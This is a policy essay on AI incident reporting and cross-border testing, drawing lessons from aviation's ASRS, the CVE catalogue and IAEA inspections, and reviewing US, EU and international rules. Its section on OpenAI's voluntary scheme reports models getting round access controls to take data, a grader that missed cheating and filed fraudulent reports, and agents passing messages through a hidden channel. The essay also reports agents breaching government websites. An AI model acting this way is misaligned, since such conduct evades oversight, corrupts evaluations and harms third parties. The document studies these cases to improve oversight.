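One incident may need all three kinds of report. Suppose Heron deletes an accounting firm's files. The developer tells the authority within days, and an engineer tells the neutral body that managers skipped a check to meet a launch date. The public gets a summary once the developer has fixed the problem. The developer should also tell the accounting firm immediately, because the firm may still be able to restore its files.

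### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines.

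The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in May 1975, but it realized that pilots would be less likely to trust the program because the FAA also punishes them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. So it asked NASA to run a new one, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. The FAA funds the system and limits punishment for people who report.

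A pilot who reports breaking a rule may still get a formal finding of a violation, but the FAA won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if the case meets four conditions. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, they are:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
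- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter with questions. They then send back the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, as proof of reporting, and NASA destroys the original report. A later administration that wanted to punish people for reporting would find no names in the files.

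ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally gets more than 10,000. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts over 2.3 million reports and more than 8,150 safety alerts in total, about one alert for every 280 reports. ASRS can't order anyone to fix a hazard, but after one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted warning that pilots might miss in bad weather. Reports also contributed to a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical moments.

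NASA acknowledges that nobody knows how many accidents ASRS has prevented. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but better engines, training and navigation also helped. The system's survival is not guaranteed. When the government invited comments on it in a routine review, AVweb's *Comments Sought On Blame-Free Aviation Incident Reporting* noted a concern that weak public support could lead to its closure. The promise not to punish is in an FAA circular, which the agency could change without a vote in Congress.

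An AI incident reporting system would have more trouble keeping reporters anonymous than aviation's does. A pilot whose name is removed from a report is one of hundreds of thousands, but there are only a few frontier AI developers, so a description of an unusual incident may be enough to identify the company. The neutral body running the system could wait to publish some cases until it has similar ones from at least three developers, and privately warn the other developers in the meantime.

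The protection should cover employees who report honest mistakes, much as ASRS covers pilots. It shouldn't stop victims from suing the company, or companies could use reports to escape responsibility for the harm they cause.

### How the CVE catalogue nearly stopped

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly known software flaw a permanent number. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is a flaw in widely used logging software. The number lets a hospital, its software supplier and a security company know they are discussing the same flaw. The catalogue has existed since 1999. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs it under a contract with the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

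On April 15, 2025, someone leaked a letter in which MITRE warned the catalogue's board that the contract would expire the next day. Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported that, after a day of alarm in the industry, CISA used an option in the contract to extend it. The Record reported that the contract was worth $57.8 million and that the extension would last 11 months, until March 16, 2026.

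MITRE had said that the old records would stay online whatever happened, but the system for numbering and describing new flaws was at risk of breaking down. Hundreds of other organizations can assign CVE numbers, but they depend on the central program to coordinate them. An AI incident record therefore needs a second body that can number new incidents, as well as copies of the existing entries.

Several groups began preparing alternatives. Some members of the catalogue's board announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, that could run it with support from more than one government. One of the foundation's officers, Kent Landfield, called the catalogue "too important to be vulnerable itself", according to Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025). The EU launched its own database of flaws, and a cybersecurity center in Luxembourg started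 a system in which organizations issue numbers independently. Some private firms reserved blocks of CVE numbers. These alternatives make a complete shutdown less likely, but different numbers for the same flaw could confuse the people trying to fix it.

CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract to remove the March 2026 deadline. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) cites sources who say the catalogue appears to have its own protected line in CISA's budget. But the contract's terms are unclear even to members of the catalogue's board, according to a summary on daily.dev. The catalogue still seems to get most of its money from one government, so a future Congress could cause another crisis by cutting that budget line.

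### What the AI rules require

AI developers face different reporting deadlines under California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the main deadlines in both laws.

| Rule | Deadline | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police |
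| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | New York State |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; for imminent danger, law enforcement |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for companies that follow the code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the law. It gives them two days to submit a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They can add details later.

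A short deadline achieves little if the law doesn't count the event as an incident. Under SB 53, a developer must report losing control of a model only if this causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach injured nobody and probably met neither test. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events".

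Europe's rules have a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes how OpenAI's agents filled a dormant wiki with posts. The incident fit none of the EU's categories cleanly because it caused no measurable harm. But agents that find an unapproved way to communicate could use it for something worse later, so testers would benefit from hearing about the incident.

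The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a wider definition that counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody gets hurt. The bill doesn't define that phrase, which arguably covers an agent that hacks a government website against its developer's wishes. The 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

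If the bill had applied to the Medicare breach and OpenAI had those facts by August 12, its report would have been due on August 15. OpenAI wrote to Australia 26 days after that, on September 10. The maximum fine is $1 million a day, so reporting that late could have led to a fine of up to $26 million. But the report would have gone to the US Commerce Department, and the bill's reporting rules don't require anyone to warn a foreign victim. Lawmakers should add a duty to notify the victim directly.

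The 72-hour deadline also gives developers a reason not to look for incidents, because a developer that never searches its logs may never learn the facts that start the 72 hours. ASRS deals with this by counting from the day a pilot knew or should have known about a violation. An AI law could do the same, and require developers to monitor their agents' activity. It could also set lower fines for incidents that a developer finds and reports itself, so that a thorough search wouldn't be more expensive than a careless one.

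When a developer doesn't look for incidents, employees and the public can still report them. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents and protects whistleblowers, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The FRONTIER Act would also let the public submit confidential reports, but it would require the Under Secretary to review only developers' reports. State attorneys general could also ask to receive the reports.

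The bill would also require large developers to submit a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. From 2028, Congress and the president would get a yearly report on incidents, with the details anonymized and combined. A tester who read only that developers lost control of four models last year, for example, would learn very little about what to test next. Testers need a record of each case, even if parts of it stay confidential.

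### OpenAI's voluntary scheme

OpenAI began publishing its own record of incidents on September 16, 2026. Any employee can flag a case of misalignment, in which a model acted against what its developer wanted. Staff then assign the case to one of three tracks. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI promises to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leadership.

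OpenAI says it publishes incident cases because decisions about AI should rest on evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *Not solved*). It started with six cases and had published 19 by mid-October. Most had happened in May or June (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

Some of these cases are useful because they reveal faults in the testing itself. One model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after getting around its access controls. The model's written reasoning included doubts about whether this was ethical. A second AI model graded the work and didn't consistently treat the behavior as a problem. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has warned that when a grader misses cheating, training rewards the cheating and makes it more likely. In another case, on October 6, the grader tried to upload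 fraudulent reports about what it had found.

In another case, research models at OpenAI used an internal software store as a message board to exchange answers between training runs that were supposed to be separate. If this happened during a test that assumes each run is independent, the results would be misleading. Unlike TWA's pilots, who never got a warning, other developers could use this case to check their own systems.

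OpenAI says it has now cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. The scheme deserves credit, since no law required it and other companies may look safer because they publish less. But OpenAI decides which cases count, and nobody outside the company can make it publish one. The slowest track will generally include complex cases that involve third parties, such as a breach of someone else's website. There can be good reasons to delay publication, since describing an unfixed flaw would help attackers, but they don't justify a delay in telling the victim.

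Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that the company would disclose more cases, but none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). Outsiders can't check this without access to the unpublished cases. METR's outside investigation of the Hugging Face hack shows that such access is possible, but that access was voluntary.

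### Why counts of incidents mislead

ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a drop of 39%. Airlines flew far fewer flights in 2020 because of the pandemic. If flights fell by 40%, reports per flight rose by about 1%. If flights fell by 30%, reports per flight fell by 13%. We can't tell from the report count which of these happened, and even reports per flight depend on how willing people are to report.

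Two aviation groups recently interpreted falling numbers of safety reports differently, and each could be right about its own program. Reports to an American charter-flight program fell by 30% between January and June 2025. Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggested that seasonal effects and better safety might explain the drop, but acknowledged that people might also be reporting less. Reports to a similar US Air Force program were on course to fall from 688 to 543 in a year, or 21%, and The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) treated the decline as a concern.

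AI use is growing so quickly that raw counts would be even more misleading. Suppose Heron's developer improves both the model and its monitoring between 2027 and 2028:

| | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 40 | 60 |
| Tasks that Heron performed | 200 million | 600 million |
| Reported incidents per 100 million tasks | 20 | 10 |
| Share of incidents that the developer notices | 20% | 60% |
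| Actual incidents | 200 | 100 |
| Actual incidents per 100 million tasks | 100 | 17 |

A newspaper could truthfully report that incidents rose by 50%, even though Heron became about six times safer per task. If a developer reduced its monitoring, it could record fewer incidents, and the newspaper could report a fall.

Outsiders can estimate the share of incidents that a developer notices by searching the same logs independently. Suppose the developer found 40 incidents from 2027, and outsiders find 25, only 5 of which the developer also found. The developer noticed a fifth of the outsiders' incidents, so if it also noticed a fifth of all incidents, there were about 200 in total (40 × 25 / 5). The real number is probably higher if both groups tend to miss the same subtle incidents.

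A count of zero incidents can also mislead. If a new model has performed 10,000 tasks without a serious incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, because a model with that rate has a 5% chance of getting through 10,000 tasks without one. At that rate, 600 million tasks a year would lead to 180,000 serious incidents.

Definitions affect the totals too. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards based on news articles, with summaries written by AI. It includes the hacks by OpenAI's agents, but also an entry titled *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Closing a safety team may well increase risk, but a total that counts it together with break-ins isn't meaningful.

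### A record that could last

Today's public incident databases rely on news articles and voluntary reports, and they don't systematically collect the information investigators need to find a cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. This record could show how an attacker tricked the agent with hidden instructions, but developers rarely share it because it may be sensitive. A common reporting format could include a public section and a confidential section for investigators.

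| Field | Why it is useful | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent number | Connects all reports about one event | Everyone |
| Dates of the event, its discovery and each notice | Shows who caused a delay | Everyone |
| Model version, tools and permissions | Lets a tester recreate the situation | Everyone, once it is safe |
| Tests the model had passed | Shows which tests missed the problem | Everyone |
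| Logs and written reasoning | Helps to find the cause | Approved investigators |
| Amount of use | Turns counts into rates | The record's keeper, with rough figures for the public |

The keeper of the record should give each event a single number, so that a report to California, a news article and a developer's own account all lead to one entry. If two entries turn out to describe the same event, the keeper should link them and never reuse either number. Corrections should appear next to the original text, because a researcher thirty years from now may want to know what people believed at the time as well as what turned out to be true.

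Usage figures should include training and evaluation, since OpenAI's first six cases came from training, evaluation or unreleased research models. Developers may regard exact figures as trade secrets, so whoever keeps the record could publish a range, such as 100 million to 300 million tasks. That is precise enough to reveal a tenfold difference in incident rates.

Several organizations in different countries should hold copies of the public record. Suppose three of them each have a 3% chance of closing every year, for unrelated reasons. If nobody replaces those that close, the chance that all three will be gone after thirty years is 21%. If the remaining ones always find a replacement within a year, the record disappears only if all three close in the same year, and the chance of that over thirty years is less than 0.1%. Requiring the organizations to replace lost copies therefore protects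 the record more than adding a fourth or fifth copy.

As with testers, a shared threat, such as a court order that all three had to obey, would undo much of this. National libraries and universities under different governments would make good custodians. Confidential logs need more caution because each copy is another target for thieves. Perhaps only two custodians should hold them, in encrypted form.

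The record should also have more than one source of money. A levy on developers could pay 40% of the cost, with several governments and insurers sharing the rest. MITRE's warning about the CVE catalogue became public one day before the money was due to run out. To avoid such short notice, contracts should require funders to give a year's notice before leaving, and the keeper should have enough savings to operate for another year. Those two years would be long enough to find another funder or move the work elsewhere.

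The main keeper of the record should not have the power to punish developers, for the same reason that the FAA asked NASA to run ASRS. CAISI, the US government's testing center, has no such power and understands the models, but the commerce secretary could redirect it in a day. An independent nonprofit with directors from several countries would be safer, and CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute could hold copies. Regulators would still receive the compulsory reports and pass the non-confidential parts to the nonprofit.

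At least one other organization should be able to take over the incident record on short notice. It should have trained staff and its own block of incident numbers. It should also run the record for a week each year without the main keeper's help, because an untested backup may fail when the main keeper closes.

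## Can testing results be trusted across borders?

Suppose the UK AI Security Institute tests an imaginary model, Heron, and Australia accepts the result instead of repeating the tests. This saves Heron's developer several weeks, and it might also help the testing system last longer. If a British government closed the institute, Australia could still have a copy of its records and people who knew its methods.

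Recognizing foreign test results helps a testing system survive only if several countries keep running some of the tests themselves. A country that only reads foreign reports saves money by not hiring testers, so it has nobody to write the next report when the foreign tester closes.

Countries that accept one another's test results also lose second opinions. Suppose each country's tester has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw in Heron, and their mistakes are unrelated. If three countries test separately, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.8% (0.2³), compared with 20% if one country tests and the other two accept its result. The countries could keep some of this protection by repeating a random share of one another's tests.

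Countries with different worries may also settle on a common standard that none of them finds demanding. If British testers had to keep their evidence secret and sent Australia only their conclusion, Australian officials couldn't tell whether the testing was careful.

### Mutual recognition and Global ACI

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts certificates from testers that another country has accredited or approved. Such an arrangement can take decades to set up. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first wanted to study each member state's inspectors. The FDA began accepting their work in 2017 and finished approving the member states in July 2019.

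Private testers can also gain recognition abroad through arrangements in which accreditation bodies accept one another's accreditations. Until the end of 2025, two world organizations ran these arrangements, ILAC mainly for laboratories and inspection bodies and IAF mainly for certifiers. On January 1, 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, a nonprofit registered in New Zealand, took over from both, and it now runs a single arrangement (Global ACI, 2026).

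The handover shows how an international body can be replaced without making existing certificates worthless. According to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, the two old organizations' marks stay valid during the transition. Global ACI's *Newsletter* gives May 1, 2027, as the target date for a common new mark. But Germany had not agreed to join at the start. In an undated notice, its accreditation body, DAkkS, says Germany will decide only after changes to Global ACI's founding documents.

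Global ACI's arrangement would do little for frontier AI today. European Accreditation says the arrangement covers eleven types of work, including testing and inspection, but a laboratory can be accredited only for tests that somebody has defined. APAC's regional arrangement for Asia and the Pacific includes certification of AI management systems, but those certificates don't cover what a model can do. Governments can also still demand their own tests.

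### What the EU AI Act asks of outsiders

The EU AI Act treats high-risk uses of AI separately from general-purpose models, and only the first group involves certifiers.

| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Software that screens job applicants | A frontier model behind a chatbot |
| Outside check | A certifier for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already need one; most other developers assess themselves | Outside evaluators, under the voluntary code of practice, with exceptions |
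| What the check produces | A certificate, if a certifier is involved | Evidence for the EU's AI Office, but no certificate |
| Main dates | December 2, 2027, for most stand-alone systems; August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026; older models have until August 2, 2027 |

In 2026, the EU postponed the original law's dates for high-risk systems. When the new dates arrive, a company that sells hiring software will normally be able to declare for itself that it complies.

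A developer that follows the code of practice for general-purpose models should normally bring in independent evaluators. It can skip them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. If more foreign testers were recognized, the second exception would be harder to use. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) notes that the code also requires evaluations to be reproducible, which would help a foreign government check them.

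The Act lets certifiers outside Europe approve high-risk systems only if the EU has an agreement with their country. An American firm couldn't use a Global ACI accreditation as a substitute for that agreement.

### Three joint tests by government institutes

The international network of government AI institutes began in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members work on common methods, but none has to accept another's results.

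In a pilot that autumn, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On school mathematics problems, Singapore first scored the model at 89.9% and the Americans at 96.4%. The institutes compared their code and found that they had extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on answer length. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

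A reading test produced a larger gap, which came from differences in set-up rather than a mistake. The Americans spent more time on their instructions to the model and told it to reason step by step. The model scored 82.7 in their test, compared with 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. If a law had required a score of 80, the model would have passed only in the United States. Countries that want to accept one another's results therefore need to agree on the set-up as well as the questions.

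Two more exercises followed in 2025. The second covered cybersecurity and safeguards in ten languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which tested AI agents. In one part, two agents faced 156 tasks in each of nine languages and passed a task if they behaved safely, for example by refusing to obtain a fake passport. The better agent passed 46% of the time on average and the other 23%.

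The grading was unreliable too. Two AI models judged the agents' behavior, and they disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. The models were usually more lenient, and they disagreed with the humans most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Tools could also fail for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a translator changed a name in a task but not in the software tool the agent had to use. Each agent was run only once in each language, so small differences between countries' results mean little. But a government should hesitate to assume that a result in English also holds in its own language.

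The United States didn't take part in the third exercise, but the others still used a version of a hacking test that CAISI, the American institute, had built and published. This is a small example of how shared methods can outlast a member's participation.

### Who could carry on alone?

The network would lose more if a leading member left than if another member did. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes leading each of the three exercises also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. In the third, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran hacking tests alongside Britain, while France and South Korea ran variations on Singapore's tests.

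Kenya and Canada had no documented role in running models in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third, but Singapore ran and scored them. If Singapore withdrew, Kenya would keep its tasks but might have no way to run them. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. The network could also have a different member repeat an old exercise each year without help from the members that first led it.

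In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, coordinated by Britain (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The new name leaves out "safety", as do the new names of the British and American institutes. Two months later the members listed eight points of agreement, including that evaluations should have clear objectives and be repeatable by others. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists five questions they hadn't settled, including what information testers should share.

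The network's first guide for outside testers, from July 2026, covers automated tests that use existing questions. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people complete a task. The omitted tests and studies cover much of what a government would want to know about Heron before accepting a foreign report.

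This could leave ten governments with a weak common standard, or it could be a sensible place to start. The guide suggests that later documents may cover the missing subjects, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority. But Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025.

### Seventy years of nuclear inspections

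The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has the longest record of inspections that rival powers support. To check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, its inspectors count the material, seal containers and install cameras. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed these checks, known as safeguards, during the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

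The legal basis is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons that join it must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognizes, including the United States and China, accept safeguards voluntarily and only on some of their civilian sites. A member can leave with three months' notice.

IAEA safeguards cost roughly €160 million a year in the mid-2020s, paid mostly from members' compulsory contributions, and covered about 190 countries. The UK AI Security Institute's £66 million budget is nearly half as much. The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, so the agency still depends heavily on one government.

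Inspectors who check only what a country declares can miss a secret program, as happened in Iraq. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites throughout the 1980s, but only after the 1991 Gulf War did they discover a large secret program to enrich uranium. In response, the IAEA wrote an additional agreement in 1997 that lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. More than 140 countries have accepted it, but it is voluntary. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The finding was correct, but the United States and its allies invaded Iraq that month.

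International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors found the problem in North Korea early, but the agency had no power to stop the country. In 1992 the inspectors' measurements suggested that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted. It refused to let them inspect two suspicious sites, expelled them in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the following month, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

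Iran accepted unusually close monitoring under a 2015 nuclear deal with six powers, and the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that it was keeping to the deal's limits. The United States left the deal in 2018 anyway. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later and reduced inspectors' access in 2021. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. That November the agency reported that it had lost track of the enriched uranium at the bombed sites. Before the attacks, it estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade.

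### What AI could copy

The IAEA survived all three crises and kept its inspectors, methods and records. It still follows North Korea's program through satellite images. An international AI testing body could copy the IAEA's system of compulsory contributions. It should also have the right to look for models that a developer hasn't declared, and it would need governments willing to act on its findings.

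The IAEA's physical checks are harder to apply to AI. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and removing plutonium from a sealed store leaves less of it there. But a thief could copy Heron onto a few drives and leave the original in place. Inspectors could count the chips in large data centers and compare the centers' power use with the training runs a developer reports, although this wouldn't show what a finished model can do.

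Politics is probably the bigger obstacle. Nuclear safeguards apply in full only to countries without nuclear weapons. Most frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, so an AI inspection system that exempted the leading powers would miss most frontier models.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to get an agreement called the Manchester Compact in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

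- People can control AI and tell when it is going wrong.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could be more useful than the text of the compact if foreign staff learn to run the tests themselves.

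On a hopeful reading, Britain has a respected institute, coordinates the existing network and can talk to both Washington and Beijing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham presents the country as an honest broker. Even a short promise to let independent experts check developers would give testers something to cite when a company refuses access.

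Skeptics can point to American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable, all obstacles reported in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. G20 declarations aren't legally binding, and a text that every member accepts may leave out who the experts are and what they can see.

Britain also has a credibility problem, since its own institute has no legal right to examine a model. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Britain would be more persuasive if it passed its own law first. That law could give the institute access within a year or two, while a G20 agreement might take much longer or never come.

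### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. The first took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November.

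None of this lets either country test the other's models. At most, it could lead to shared test methods that each country uses on its own developers' models. Both might find the methods useful, but neither would have much reason to believe the other's results.

Former American officials think AI talks with China would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities even without trust, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two sides need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Cybersecurity is a plausible place to begin, since a runaway hacking agent could harm both countries.

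There are also strong reasons to doubt that testing results can be trusted across borders. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes fierce competition and American accusations that China has stolen AI technology. A government might hesitate to report an incident that reveals what its best models can do. Existing channels have failed before. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

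The next round of U.S.-China AI talks was still due as of November 17. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. It isn't clear that Beijing would have to send a warning if a Chinese lab's agent broke into an American health agency's website, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia.

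The two governments could fix part of this without trusting each other. They could name the offices that must answer, list a few kinds of incident that always require a warning, and practice sending them. Washington and Moscow sent test messages over their Cold War hotline every hour, so both knew somebody was at the other end.
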